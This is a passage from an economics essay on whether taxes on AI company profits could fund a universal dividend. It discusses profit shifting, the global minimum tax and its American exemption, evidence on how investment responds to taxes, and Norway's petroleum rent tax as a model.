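Even the lower estimates come from a world with modest profit taxes. A company that moves 100 dollars of profit from a country with a 25 per cent rate to one with a 5 per cent rate saves 20 dollars. If the first country charged 60 per cent to fund a dividend, the company would save 55 dollars, and companies would go to much more trouble to shift their profits. Automation would also remove the evidence that Tørsløv and colleagues relied on, because a subsidiary with enormous profits and no staff would no longer be unusual.

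### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. If a group pays less than that in some country, the agreement allows governments to collect the difference. The country where the group reports the profit can collect it first. If it doesn't, the group's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. Britain, Japan and most members of the European Union began to apply the rules in 2024.

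The minimum tax exempts some profit, eventually equal to 5 per cent of a group's payroll plus 5 per cent of its physical assets. A data-centre company with no employees might have buildings and machines worth 400 in a country, earn a profit of 100 there and pay tax at 5 per cent. The exemption would cover 20 of the profit, and the other 80 would be taxed a further 10 per cent, or 8. Since 5 per cent of the assets is close to a normal return, the minimum tax falls mainly on economic rent, though it was not designed to.

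The Trump administration rejected the agreement, and in January 2026 the participating countries accepted a compromise that exempts groups with an American parent from the second and third steps. These groups still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The United States applies its own minimum tax of roughly 12.6 to 14 per cent to their foreign profits. That tax is calculated on a company's combined foreign profits, so a company can offset a low rate in one country with a high one in another.

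Since most of the leading AI companies are American, the exemption covers much of the profit that a dividend would have to draw on. Washington can still tax these companies heavily, but other governments can no longer use the agreement to make up the difference if the United States taxes them lightly. Even if the minimum applied to everyone, 15 per cent would be too low to protect the tax that a dividend needs. Replacing American taxes on wages and paying 12,000 dollars to every adult would take about a third of all profits in the fully automated case, and a country that charged a third would still lose 18 dollars for every 100 dollars of profit that companies moved to a country at the minimum. The agreement is useful here mainly as proof that many governments can coordinate a tax on profits, though the American exemption shows how easily a large country can weaken it.

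### How investment responds

Taxes on profits can also reduce investment. The best recent evidence comes from the United States, which in 2017 cut its federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent and let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024), in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History*, compared firms whose taxes fell a lot with firms whose taxes fell little. They estimate that the law raised corporate investment in physical assets by about 11 per cent. It also reduced corporate tax revenue by about 40 per cent at first, so the extra investment fell far short of paying for the cut.

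These numbers give a rough value for k, the fall in investment, in percentage points of output, for each point added to the tax rate. Suppose an economy invests a fifth of its output, and all of that investment responds by 11 per cent to a 14-point change in the tax rate. Investment would then change by 2.2 per cent of output, and k would be about 0.16. With a k above 0.1, no profit tax could fund a large enough dividend in that economy. This estimate of k is too high for a tax designed to fund a dividend, because part of the response in 2017 came from the immediate deduction, which a cash-flow tax would keep. It may be too low in another respect, because a tax on capital does more lasting damage to investment once machines need no workers.

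The evidence on how firms respond to the deduction alone is clearer. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied two periods when the United States let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year. Investment in qualifying equipment rose by about 10 per cent in the first period and 17 per cent in the second, relative to equipment that did not qualify. Firms responded to cash they would receive at once and hardly at all to tax savings in later years. Small firms responded nearly twice as strongly as big ones. This supports the theoretical case for deducting investment immediately, though a few giant AI companies might respond less than the average American firm.

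### Norway's oil

Norway has taxed oil and gas profits at a very high rate for decades, and companies have continued to invest. They pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22 per cent and a special petroleum tax of 71.8 per cent. Companies subtract the corporate tax before calculating the special tax, so the special tax takes 56 per cent of their profit (71.8 per cent of the remaining 78), and the two taxes together take 78 per cent.

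Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax. A company that spends 100 on a platform deducts all of it in the same year, which saves 56 in special tax. If the company has no profit to deduct the spending from, the state pays it the tax value of the loss in cash. The company also deducts the same 100 from the ordinary corporate tax over six years. The state therefore bears most of the cost of each platform, as the theory of rent taxes recommends, and companies have kept building them. Unusually generous deductions that parliament granted during the pandemic also encouraged some of the recent investment.

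Norway puts its petroleum revenue into a public fund, which is now worth around 2 trillion dollars and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. A fiscal rule limits government withdrawals to the fund's expected real return, about 3 per cent a year, or more than 10,000 dollars for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Norway spends this money through the ordinary budget, but it could pay an equal dividend of that size if it gave up the public services the money funds. An American fund would need about 120 trillion dollars to pay the same amount per person, more than the value of all listed American companies.

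Norway's experience shows that a rich democracy can tax rent at nearly 80 per cent without driving the industry away, and can save most of the proceeds for thirty years. But it isn't evidence that such a system can sustain demand, because Norway sells almost all its oil and gas to foreigners, who mostly pay for it out of wages earned elsewhere. Its oil and gas companies don't depend on customers who live on the tax.

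The tax works largely because the oil cannot move. A company that dislikes the rate can leave, but the field stays under the North Sea and another company can apply for the licence. An AI company's main assets are software, data and skilled staff. It can assign ownership of a model to a subsidiary anywhere and run the model in any country with enough electricity. Data centres are fixed once built, but the company can build the next one elsewhere, and customers may not notice.

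Oil profits are also easier to measure than AI profits. Oil companies could hide profit by selling crude cheaply to their own foreign refineries, so a Norwegian council sets the price they must use for tax, based on what similar oil sells for on the open market. No such market exists for the right to use an AI company's most advanced model, which the company might license only to its own subsidiaries.

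Even firms that cannot easily leave will resist a tax like this. In 2022 the Norwegian government proposed a 40 per cent tax on the rent from salmon farming, which depends on the country's sheltered fjords. Salmon companies' share prices plunged, several companies paused investments, and parliament settled on 25 per cent. Oil companies, by contrast, had agreed to heavy taxes when Norway's oil industry was young, before much of the money had been invested. A government that waited until AI profits were large would likewise face owners who already counted the money as theirs.
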